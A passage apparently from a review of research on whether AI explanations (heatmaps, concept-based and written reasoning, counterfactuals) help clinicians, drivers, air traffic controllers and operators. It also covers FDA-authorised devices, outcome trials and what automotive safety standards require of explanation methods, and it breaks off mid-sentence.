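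Results from other example-based systems are less encouraging. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, matching images had no significant effect on accuracy. In Gallée and colleagues' study, typical examples made doctors more confident in both right and wrong predictions. A similar case can mislead in the same way as a heatmap if the model picked it for the wrong reason.

Concept-based explanations, which describe the image in terms that doctors already use, also look promising. The most informative comparison is between two studies of prostate MRI. Gulum and colleagues showed heatmaps to 10 radiologists, who found them hard to understand and of no clinical use, mainly because the heatmaps marked the wrong places. Hamm and colleagues gave seven radiologists an interactive system based on concepts, and reported better understanding, trust and scoring of tumours. The studies used different models,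 though, and part of the difference may be that one model located tumours better.

The two melanoma studies are larger, and their system also explains its answers in terms that dermatologists use. It produced a significant gain of 2.8 points in one study and no significant gain in the other. Clinicians in a six-hospital study of fetal ultrasound rated concept-based explanations as useful in most cases, but these ratings do not show that decisions improved.

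Clinicians' preferences are a poor guide for choosing between designs. The clinicians in the study by Bergomi and colleagues preferred SHAP, which they found simple, to the decision tree. The researchers timed two of them, who spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and more than 30 on a decision tree. Bergomi and colleagues suspect that the tree, which takes more effort to read, might reduce over-reliance, but they could not test this because every clinician saw both before answering.

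Few experiments with clinicians have directly compared types of explanation. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026) notes that several earlier studies evaluated only one type, so their results cannot show whether another would have done better.

### Written reasoning for radiologists

Language models can give reasons in words, which a doctor can check against the scan. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups and gave them 20 cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The other three groups each saw output from GPT-4 in a different form: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning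 that led to a single diagnosis. GPT-4 was an old model by the time the study appeared.

| Output | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% for the first diagnosis |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

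Radiologists shown an AI's step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 points better than those shown a short answer, a much larger benefit than the heatmap studies found. The difference was barely statistically significant, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 14.2 points.

Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice. The AI was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it gave a short answer, and one extra correct answer could account for up to 5 points of that advantage. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It had no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which all three forms of the AI's answer were equally right or equally wrong, but they point out that this analysis leaves out cases where the AI's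 help made the most difference.

The last column of the table does not support Spitzer and colleagues' view that the reasoning worked by helping radiologists spot the AI's errors. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed 30% of wrong diagnoses, about the same as with a short answer. They were more likely to accept correct diagnoses, particularly when the explanation contained a mistake (94%, compared with 81% with a short answer). The reasoning seems to have worked by making correct diagnoses more convincing.

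Doctors who were given a list of five diagnoses followed the AI's wrong first choice more than twice as often as the other groups did. This is a warning for anyone designing explanations to encourage reflection, because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses and a list should have made them more critical. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages doctors from considering others. The list also gave only a brief reason for each diagnosis, whereas the design by Cabitza and colleagues included the evidence against a diagnosis, which may be the important difference.

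## Experiments with drivers, air traffic controllers and operators

Clinicians can usually finish reading an explanation before they act. Bergomi and colleagues timed two clinicians, who spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart. A car at 50 km/h travels about 235 metres in that time, and drivers of partly automated cars may have to take over in much less. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) recorded 41 drivers in a full-scale simulator and focuses on the first seconds after the car hands back control, when the risk is higher.

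A doctor uses AI advice to make a diagnosis, while the driver of an automated car mostly watches a system that is working normally. By the time the driver reads an explanation, the car may already have braked or changed lanes.

### What time pressure does

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested how people use AI advice when they are in a hurry. In their main experiment, 316 members of the public followed logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-rate one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It explained each recommendation by naming an intermediate symptom that led to it. Some participants had an on-screen countdown timer. In the table, bad advice means a second-rate or wrong medicine.

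| | Score without timers | Score with timers | Bad advice followed without timers | Bad advice followed with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Advice and explanation shown first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Advice and explanation shown after an initial answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

Under time pressure, people still did much worse without advice. But those who saw the advice first followed far more of the bad advice when they were hurried. Every recommendation came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations made this problem better or worse. With the timers on, participants also took about 40 seconds or more per puzzle, much longer than a driver may have.

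Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice reduced over-reliance under time pressure. An air traffic controller could answer first if a problem were several minutes away, but a driver can't if the car has already braked.

Another approach is to match explanations to the time available. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for the control tower at Alicante airport in Spain, which suggests the order in which aircraft should use the runway. Controllers should be able to take in an overview of traffic in under 5 seconds, a change of order and its main reason in under 10, and the data behind the change in under a minute. Reviewing a log after the shift takes one to five minutes.

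The shortest explanation gives the time the aircraft is expected to use the runway. This is quick to read, but it states the result of the calculation and hardly explains it. The reading times are also design targets. Controllers had tried only rough prototypes, in early sessions that led the designers to remove unnecessary levels.

### Wrong explanations in automated cars

An explanation can be wrong even when the car drives correctly. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people 10- to 30-second videos of a simulated self-driving car. A voice and a dashboard display explained what the car was doing and why. Each participant saw nine scenes in three versions, with the same driving but different explanations. In one scene, the correct explanation was that the car was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. The explanation in the second version called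 the pedestrian a cyclist, and the one in the third also said that the car was merging right.

| Explanation | Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | Confidence in its driving (0–10) | Would rather rely on the car than take control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.59 | 5.16 | 37% |
| Wrong reason | 3.48 | 3.68 | 24% |
| Wrong action and wrong reason | 2.71 | 2.84 | 16% |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that wrong explanations made people lose confidence in driving that had not changed. The reaction is reasonable, because a passenger who hears the car call a pedestrian a cyclist may wonder what else it has misidentified. Whether the passenger is right depends on whether the explanation comes from the same computation as the driving. In the tests of ORION and AutoVLA, the meaning of the written reasons had little or no effect on the car's path.

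Every version of the experiment included explanations, so it does not show that correct explanations are better than none. Participants also saw each scene three times, which probably made the errors easier to notice than on a real journey.

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic setting in *A Transparency Paradox?*. Wearing virtual reality headsets and seated at a steering wheel and pedals, 39 people took three automated rides of about four to five minutes each. On one ride, the spoken explanations were deliberately vague, for example saying "road user" instead of "pedestrian". On the other two they were specific, but 1 of 22 was wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 were wrong on the other. None of the errors affected the driving.

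Perceived safety averaged 4.93 on a seven-point scale when almost all of the specific explanations were right, but 3.86 when half were wrong. Anxiety rose from 2.79 to 3.93. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations also made people feel less safe, but perceived safety on the ride with vague explanations averaged 4.89, which was not significantly different from 4.93.

One participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to check that the car was making the right decisions. Feeling obliged to check is a nuisance for a passenger but could be useful for someone who has to supervise the car. Omeiza and colleagues did not let participants take control, so the experiment cannot show whether more anxious participants would have intervened sooner, or intervened when they shouldn't have.

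Two other groups did measure how people drove. Kaufman and colleagues describe an experiment by Koo and colleagues, who gave drivers in a simulator messages about how the car was acting, why it was acting, or both. Drivers drove more safely with both but preferred to hear only why. Omeiza and colleagues describe a display by Kunze and colleagues that showed the car's uncertainty at the edge of the driver's vision. The display reduced workload and improved takeovers. It gave no reasons, but drivers could take it in without looking away from the road. These results fit the chest X-ray findings, where the network's confidence was a better guide to its errors than the location of the heatmap.

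Explanations can also increase drivers' mental workload. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) compared three levels of explanation and found that one of them increased both workload and trust, regardless of the form in which drivers received it.

### Expert and student controllers in Toulouse

One of an air traffic controller's main tasks is to resolve conflicts, in which aircraft are on course to come too close together. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tool for this in a simulator in Toulouse. The participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. The tool used a genetic algorithm, a search program that repeatedly varies and combines possible solutions and keeps mostly the best.

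In the "black box" version, controllers saw the proposed routes and the instructions to give the pilots. The other version added a heatmap of the routes the program had tried, with safe areas in green and conflicts in red. Unlike a Grad-CAM heatmap, this one can be used to answer "what if" questions, such as whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right.

Participants wore a headset that recorded electrical activity in the brain. Cartocci and colleagues estimated mental workload as

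$$W=\frac{\theta_{\text{frontal}}}{\alpha_{\text{parietal}}}$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of slow waves at the front of the head, which tends to rise with mental effort, and $\alpha$ is the strength of somewhat faster waves towards the back, which tends to fall. They used a similar measure for acceptance, and questionnaires for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Effect of the heatmap | Students compared with experts |
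|---|---|---|
| Workload, from brain signals | Lower (p = 0.034) | No significant difference |
| Acceptance, from brain signals | Not significant (p = 0.070) | No significant difference |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher (p = 0.048) | Students higher (p = 0.002) |
| Expected benefit to their work | Not significant (p = 0.62) | Students higher (p < 0.001) |

Students were more open to the tool with or without a heatmap. Expertise did not significantly change the heatmap's effect on any of the four outcomes, though with 21 people the experiment could have missed all but a large difference. The two positive results for the heatmap are also tentative, because neither has a p-value below 0.0125, which a strict correction for testing four outcomes would require.

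The claim that the heatmap made controllers more willing to use the tool is not safe to rely on. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* appears to describe the same participants, since their numbers, ages and jobs match, but it reports the opposite result. On the same two questions, controllers found the black box significantly more acceptable than the heatmap (p = 0.033). In interviews, all 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because it let them decide faster. The earlier paper covers more scenarios and a third type of display, which may explain some of the disagreement.

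Lower workload is not necessarily good either, because the controllers may have checked the solution less rather than understood it more easily. Experts also worried that the heatmap would hide important information on the radar screen. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure speed, accuracy or errors. In the sessions the earlier paper describes, controllers drew their own solution after seeing the AI's. Checking whether those solutions kept the aircraft apart would have been a more useful test.

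The interviews suggest that explanations may be more useful in training, when controllers have time to study them. Some students began to doubt their own solution when the AI proposed a different one. An explanation might help them choose between the two, but it might also lead them to abandon a good solution.

### The TAPAS trials

TAPAS, a European research project, tested two AI systems with operational staff from Spain's air navigation service. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, reports a three-day simulation of each system.

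One system proposed flight delays the day before to keep parts of the airspace from becoming too crowded. Neural networks chose the delays, and a decision tree trained to imitate the networks supplied the explanations. Staff thought the explanations were appropriate but sometimes hard to access, and too detailed during operations. They trusted an existing program that assigns delays without explaining them, because it solves the problem.

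The other system looked for conflicts up to 10 minutes ahead and proposed ways to resolve them. Although TAPAS was a project on explainable AI, this system had no separate explanation component. It showed controllers the aircraft involved, the time to the conflict, how close the aircraft would come and a ranked list of solutions. Most controllers thought more information would not necessarily have improved their understanding in the time they had. They wanted a single reliable solution by default, with the option to see others. They also tended to accept solutions they would not have chosen themselves, as long as these resolved the conflict.

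In some runs, the system acted on its own while the controllers monitored it, and the researchers introduced malfunctions. The controllers noticed every malfunction and took over successfully. This is encouraging, but Valle and colleagues had expected it from well-trained staff. The controllers feared that they would lose the skills needed to take over if they only monitored for long periods, and a three-day simulation cannot test whether this happens. The takeovers also do not show that explanations help, since this system did not explain how it reached its decisions.

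CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, an article from the European Commission's research results service, quotes the project's coordinator on "impressive user acceptance". The evidence in the paper comes from questionnaires, observation and group discussions. The paper does not state the number of participants or compare decisions made with and without explanations. Controllers could accept a system that makes their decisions worse. Valle and colleagues call for further research with more extensive measures of human performance.

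### Maintenance and control rooms

Maintenance engineers often have hours or days to decide, so they could use more detailed explanations. *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), a systematic review by Risqi, Tjahjono and Palade, covers 63 articles from manufacturing, energy, transport and other fields. It concludes that systems should fit engineers' working routines and cognitive needs as well as predict accurately. Its abstract does not separate studies that measured maintenance decisions from those that collected opinions, so it is hard to judge the strength of the evidence from the number of articles.

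Researchers have also used a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), one group had an AI panel that showed the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm went off, along with the steps to take. The other group found and followed the procedure without the AI's suggestions. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups of 23 with different kinds of support, one of which included AI.

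Comparing groups in this way is better than asking operators whether they like a display, because researchers can record how the operators respond to alarms. But the AI panel supplied an early warning, a cause and a procedure together, so, as with COMPOSER, a better result could come from any of them. A third group that received the warning and the procedure without the cause would show what the explanation added. Results from students in a simulated chemical plant may also not apply to experienced power grid operators, who deal with different faults and often have less time.

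### Comparison with the clinical experiments

Ud Din and colleagues found 34 medical imaging studies that measured effects on decisions. The evidence from transport is much weaker. Of the seven driving and air traffic projects above whose methods are clear, five relied on ratings, interviews, observation or physical signals. These were the experiments by Kaufman and colleagues and by Omeiza and colleagues, the Toulouse sessions, TAPAS and the Alicante assistant. The other two, by Koo and colleagues and by Kunze and colleagues, measured how well people drove. Swaroop and colleagues also measured decisions, but on puzzles.

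In both driving and medicine, people's preferences seem to be a poor guide to which explanations help them most. Drivers in Koo and colleagues' study liked one kind of message but drove more safely with another. Similarly, clinicians preferred the SHAP chart to a decision tree that might have made them think harder. The effect of expertise is harder to compare, because researchers in medicine measured whether experienced readers resisted wrong advice, but the Toulouse experiment did not test this in controllers.

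The experiments also tested different mistakes. Clinicians saw wrong advice, often with an explanation that made it look reasonable, while passengers saw correct driving with a wrong explanation, which is unpleasant but much less dangerous. The case that matters most for safety is a car that is about to hit someone while showing the driver a plausible message that the road is clear. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning drivers in a simulator to see no message, a signal of uncertainty or a full explanation, and counting how many take over in time when the car fails.

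Such a test would be harder to run with controllers, who are difficult to recruit. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues describe MAHALO, a European project on AI for resolving conflicts between aircraft, and even that project had only 35 working controllers in its final trials. For maintenance engineers and grid operators, there is too little evidence to say whether explanations help them more or less than they help clinicians.

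## Explanations in systems already in use

In the experiments with clinicians, drivers and controllers, researchers made sure that people saw an explanation, but companies that sell AI systems often leave explanations out. Medicine has the best records of this, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, with summaries of what they do. Lui and Wang (2026) point out in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* that these summaries are among the few regulatory documents that hospitals and patient advocates can routinely read.

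### What authorised medical devices show

McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, read the summaries of 104 AI products that help doctors interpret medical images and that the FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. They grouped the products by the kind of explanation they give, and the products in the largest group gave no explanation.

| Type of product | Share of the 104 | What the doctor gets |
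|---|---|---|
| Triage | 59% | A flag that moves a suspicious scan up the queue |
| Detection | 19% | Marks on suspicious areas |
| All others | 22% | Usually a score or category, sometimes with marks |

Triage products account for most of the missing explanations. Under the FDA's definition, they do not mark where the problem is. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull are of this type, so a doctor learns that a scan may show a bleed and then has to find it. The doctor has to read the whole scan anyway, which makes the missing location less of a concern. A greater danger is that someone will treat an unflagged scan as clear. The FDA has reminded health care providers in a letter that triage products for blocked brain arteries cannot rule out a blockage.

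Most of the products that explained their output showed where the finding was, for example with a box or a heatmap. Five described the finding in words such as "round", five gave measurements such as its size, and one showed similar images from the training data. None offered counterfactuals. Ud Din and colleagues thought that examples and counterfactuals had done best in experiments with clinicians, but companies had hardly begun to sell them.

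Even these counts are on the high side, because McNamara and colleagues treated anything on the screen that supports the prediction as an explanation. If a product is designed to find lung nodules, a box around a nodule is the prediction itself. The box shows the doctor where to look, but not why the model marked that spot.

The figures also stop in 2023, and newer products may provide more explanation. The FDA authorised 168 AI devices in 2024, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

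Research on portable imaging suggests that developers still often leave out explanations. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies, and 15 did not mention explanation. In three, only the developers used explanations, and in the other two, users saw them. None of the 20 tested whether users understood an explanation or changed a decision because of it.

### Few devices have evidence from trials

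A doctor could reasonably rely on a product that gives no explanations if trials had shown that it helps patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for such trials for every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026).

| Devices | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
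| Trial results posted in the register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial measured outcomes such as death or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices but only three of the 34 devices that have a registered trial. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome measured was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patients' health.

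The paper's title overstates what its method can show. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the registered trials through links on the FDA's own pages, which could miss trials that began after a device was cleared. They also searched a medical database for device names, but papers do not always name the product tested. The true number is probably higher than three.

It is unlikely to be much higher, though, because a separate analysis found a similar result. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined 691 devices and found that data from randomised trials were reported for six and patient outcomes for three. The study design was not reported for 323 of the devices.

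Hospitals often cannot find out how accurate a product is. Fewer than a fifth of the devices authorised in 2024 had complete public figures for sensitivity (the share of sick patients a test identifies as sick) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it identifies as healthy).

### Hospital warning systems

Unlike most of these devices, the sepsis alerts TREWS and COMPOSER show staff the main reasons for a warning. The studies of their live use did not measure the effect of showing those reasons.

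Epic, which supplies hospital record software, makes a much more widely used sepsis model. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that more than half of American hospitals deployed it. They also cite a study in which it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all inpatients.

Better explanations would have done little for the patients the model missed, because the list of reasons appears only with an alert. They could have helped with the false alarms, but ward staff who receive alerts for nearly a fifth of their patients have little time to read explanations. The model's main fault was its poor accuracy, which a hospital could have discovered by first running it on its own patients without showing staff the alerts, as the COMPOSER team did.

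### An emergency department during COVID-19

In March 2020, UC San Diego Health began running a neural network on chest X-rays from its two emergency departments. The software coloured each point of the image according to the estimated probability of consolidation, a sign of pneumonia. Physicians could open the coloured version beside the ordinary X-ray. Carlile, Hurt and colleagues asked 45 physicians three short questions about the tool during their shifts and collected answers for 202 X-rays (*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, 2020).

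For 41 of the 202 (20%), the physician reported that the coloured image contributed to a decision. Physicians could name more than one kind of decision.

| What the tool contributed to | X-rays |
|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 12 |
| Further tests | 11 |
| Length of stay in the department | 11 |
| Final diagnosis | 6 |
| Admission or discharge | 4 |
| Something else | 9 |

Ud Din and colleagues cite the study by Carlile and colleagues as evidence that physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing Grad-CAM heatmaps, but the study does not support this. Carlile and colleagues did not record what the physicians would have diagnosed without the tool, and in six cases the physicians reported an effect on the final diagnosis. Several also ordered COVID-19 tests because of the heatmaps, and some of those tests came back positive.

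The tool's network was trained to estimate the probability of consolidation at every point, so the coloured image was its prediction and not a separate explanation produced by a method such as Grad-CAM. All the physicians saw the same kind of image, so the study cannot show what an explanation adds.

Physicians in a busy department found the tool easy to use for most of the X-rays, but it made no difference to their decisions on four out of five. That may have been sensible, because many X-rays are clear enough to read without help, and in earlier testing the tool's network wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the images without pneumonia (a specificity of 72.6%).

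The answers are also a weak measure of benefit. Physicians could decline to take part, and those who liked the tool may have been more willing to answer. Nobody checked whether the 41 decisions were better. Carlile and colleagues presented the study as a source of hypotheses and planned a randomised trial to follow it.

### Fetal ultrasound at six hospitals

Sonographers estimate a fetus's weight from measurements of its head, abdomen and thigh bone. The measurements are reliable only if each image shows the right cross-section. In *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a network that outlines the anatomy, grades features such as symmetry and magnification, and uses these to decide whether the image is good enough.

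Concept-based explanation is promising in ultrasound because the sonographer could act on it at once. For example, a sonographer who is told that the head is not symmetrical has a reason to move the probe. A heatmap on a finished scan rarely provides such a practical next step.

Bashir and colleagues showed 12 still images with their explanations to 46 clinicians from six Danish hospitals, who rated the explanations useful in 75% of cases. Experts rated them useful in 80% of cases and trainees in 67%, although trainees have the most to gain from feedback. Two experts separately checked 120 images and agreed with the explanations in 74% of cases. If about a quarter of the feedback is doubtful, trainees are the least likely to notice.

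The study was "prospective" only in that the team recorded 100 new scans and then ran the software on the recordings. No clinician received feedback while scanning a patient, and the team did not measure whether the software improved anyone's scans. Live use may also be harder. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* warns that a heatmap that looks plausible on one stored frame may change on the next.

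Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless count this study among the four of their 51 that reached real or nearly real clinical use. The other three include the San Diego study and one by Liu and colleagues, who reported significantly better diagnosis of narrowed neck arteries at three centres. Live use can therefore produce a positive result, but three studies are too few to show when it does.

### Cars, air traffic, power grids and railways

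Transport and infrastructure have no public list comparable to the FDA's, so it is much harder to tell which systems are in routine use. Announcements are a poor substitute. The praise for TAPAS, for example, was based on short simulations.

Driverless taxis are the clearest example of explanations in routine use. In Waymo's cars, a screen shows passengers the vehicles and pedestrians the car has detected and its planned path, but little about how it made its decision. Passengers cannot take over the driving, so the screen serves mainly to reassure them. When Waymo argues in public that its cars are safe, it mostly compares their crash rates with those of human drivers.

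Air traffic control is further behind, since most of its AI tools have not gone beyond trials and simulations. The delay program that the Spanish staff in the TAPAS trials already trusted gives no explanations.

In power grids, the value of explanations depends on the task. Electricity companies have used neural networks to forecast demand since the 1990s. Operators learn within hours whether a forecast was right, so they can build up a record of when to trust the model. Blackouts are too rare for anyone to build up such a record for the stability models that predict them. Good explanations would be more useful for these models, but engineers' use of the models is still developing.

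Explanations are least necessary in track inspection. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, uses trains that photograph the track and software that picks out possible faults in the photographs, which staff then check. If the software reports a missing fastener, a person can see whether the fastener is there, and a heatmap would add little. As with the hospital alerts, faults that the software misses are the harder problem.

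### Developers and end users

Explanations may help the people who build a product even if they never appear in it. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026), a review from Lund University, examines where explanations are used in building and running machine-learning systems (MLOps). It covers 219 papers from 2020 to 2025.

The review found more research on systems after release than at any other stage, both for developers who monitor a model and for people who use it to make decisions. Its table of uses for people outside the development team lists 76 papers, about a third of the total, but some of these are about finding errors, which is often a developer's job. Most of the review's other papers concern tasks such as cleaning data, choosing inputs, testing a model and watching for faults, so research on explanation seems to serve developers more than end users.

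Explanations suit developers, who can use them to monitor a model over time. Suppose the lactate reading usually changes a sepsis model's predicted risk by an average of 6 points, but one month the average falls to 1. The laboratory may have changed the format of its results, so the model no longer receives them. A doctor could not see this from any single explanation, but an engineer who tracks the averages could find and repair the fault. In one study in the review, Duckworth and colleagues used explanations similarly to identify how emergency department patients had changed during the pandemic.

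The review cannot show how often companies do any of this, because it counts papers rather than systems in use. Its proportions also depend partly on the search. The team searched Google Scholar for explanation combined with particular tasks, such as clustering, and read the first ten pages of results for each. A longer list of developers' tasks would have produced more papers about developers.

The explanations developers receive may be wrong too. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* found that many studies assumed, without testing, that their explanations were faithful to the model. Wrong explanations matter less for developers, who can check them by retraining the model or examining the data. A doctor with a patient waiting usually has to accept or reject an explanation as it stands. The review also found that systems rarely store explanations, which makes it hard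 to establish later what a user saw before a mistake.

### Tested outcomes or explanations

Some researchers think hospitals should ask for better trials instead of explanations. London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine has always relied on treatments nobody fully understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Plausible theories have also supported treatments that turned out not to work. On this view, a hospital should care most about whether a system has reliably helped patients like its own.

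Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, base a similar conclusion on the weaknesses of explanation methods. Like Rudin, they point out that a heatmap shows only where a network responded. They accept that explanations can help developers find faults and auditors examine a model as a whole, but they object to using explanations to justify a decision about one patient and recommend thorough validation instead.

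*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women. Researchers randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to be read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
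| False alarms | No increase | – |
| Cancers found between screenings | 12% fewer (not significant) | – |

In earlier results from the same trial, AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. A health service could reasonably adopt the system on this evidence without knowing how the network recognises a tumour. But the trial has not shown that fewer women die. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial tested a prediction together with a simple kind of explanation. Nobody knows how much the marks contributed to the results.

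The usual reply is that a trial gives an average, which doctors cannot use to identify which outputs are wrong. With AI support, screening still missed 195 of every 1,000 cancers, and a radiologist cannot tell from the trial whether a particular mammogram is one of the missed cases.

Heatmaps did little to overcome this limitation in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Chapagai and colleagues found that a network's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes, so doctors who want to know which outputs to doubt would probably gain more from a well-tested measure of uncertainty.

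A better argument for explanations is that a trial covers only one version of the software, in particular hospitals, with particular patients. Zech and colleagues studied pneumonia networks that recognised particular hospitals. Such a network might do well in a trial at those hospitals and still fail elsewhere. Developers might find this shortcut by examining heatmaps before a trial, although more trials in different places would also expose it.

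Trials are least useful where failures are rare. Suppose a driverless car causes deaths at an unknown rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without causing any is

$$P(\text{no deaths})=e^{-\lambda n}$$

American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles. A self-driving car with a rate of exactly one would still have a 37% chance of driving its first 100 million miles without a death. That chance falls to 5% only after about 300 million miles, and a major software update would make the earlier miles less informative. A large taxi fleet can eventually drive that far, and less serious crashes provide evidence sooner. Grid operators and airlines cannot wait for enough blackouts or collisions, so their engineers have to rely more on simulation and on examining the model itself. This gives them a stronger reason to want explanations than a hospital that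 can run a trial.

In medicine, there is a strong case for judging AI by patient outcomes, but it does not justify most of the products now on sale. Most of the 1,357 authorised devices come without a trial of patient outcomes, and many also come without an explanation.

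## What regulators and safety standards ask for

Companies can sell medical AI without explanations because few rules require them. Most rules require information about the system as a whole, such as its purpose, its accuracy and the conditions in which it may fail. For example, a hospital that buys a sepsis alert might learn that it catches 80% of cases and that one alert in five is correct. If a rule also required an explanation of each output, the doctor would learn that a particular patient's alert came mainly from a high lactate level. Regulators often call both kinds of information "transparency", although a product can provide either one without the other.

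### What a safety case needs

In transport and infrastructure, engineers usually have to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a broad claim, for example that a car will brake in time for pedestrians on city streets in daylight. Engineers divide this into narrower claims, which might be that the camera system detects a pedestrian at 40 metres and that the brakes respond within a certain time. They keep dividing the claims until they can support each one with a test result, a calculation or a record of how the part was built.

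Explanations of single outputs rarely support the claims in a safety case. A heatmap may correctly show that a car's neural network responded to the pedestrian in one image, but the safety case needs to establish how often the network misses pedestrians, what makes it miss them and what the car does next.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, 2024) proposes organising the safety argument around the known weaknesses of AI. Developers show that their system doesn't have each weakness, and the paper applies this method to a driverless regional train. Explanations could help here, because a single heatmap can reveal that a network relies on a shortcut. They are much less useful for showing that no shortcut exists, because even a thousand sensible heatmaps don't rule out a bad one. The safety argument also leaves out any weakness that nobody has identified.

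Lefebvre-Renard, Lebe and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that strict standards currently restrict AI on railways to uses that are not safety-critical. They think changing this requires robustness, explainability and a clear definition of the conditions in which the system may operate. They consider methods from other industries ready for use on railways. This is optimistic for explanation methods, which would bring the same problems with faithfulness that researchers have found in medicine and driving.

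### Nineteen criteria from the driving standards

An explanation is the right kind of evidence at some stages of safety work but not at others. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) examined four documents on driving and machine-learning safety to find out what evidence each stage requires.

| Document | Subject |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems |
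| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise without a fault, such as low sun dazzling a camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles |
| AMLAS (2021) | University of York guidance on assuring machine learning |

They derived 19 criteria covering seven stages, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. They then scored six classes of explanation method, giving each class two points for every criterion its type of output could meet, one for every criterion it could partly meet and none for the rest. The scores do not reflect how accurate a particular explanation is.

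The clearest mismatch is that safety analysis deals with chains of causes, which SHAP does not show. ISO/PAS 8800 describes how a condition such as glare can activate a weakness in the AI, causing an error that spreads through the system. Engineers have to identify these weaknesses and errors in their safety analysis. SHAP gives them a ranked list of inputs, which may have glare at the top but does not show what the glare led to. Computing the list more accurately would not add this information.

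A structural causal model does have the right form. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and equations for the size of each effect. The table gives the scores for all six classes, with totals based on the number of criteria each class met.

| Method | Met | Partly met | Failed | Points out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
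| Counterfactuals | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Written reasoning | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

Causal models had their largest advantage in hazard identification. This stage has four criteria: a directed chain of causes, the size of each effect, control for misleading correlations, and a list of the conditions that trigger errors. The maximum is therefore 8 points. Causal models scored 8, and the best of the other methods, counterfactuals, scored 3. The gap is

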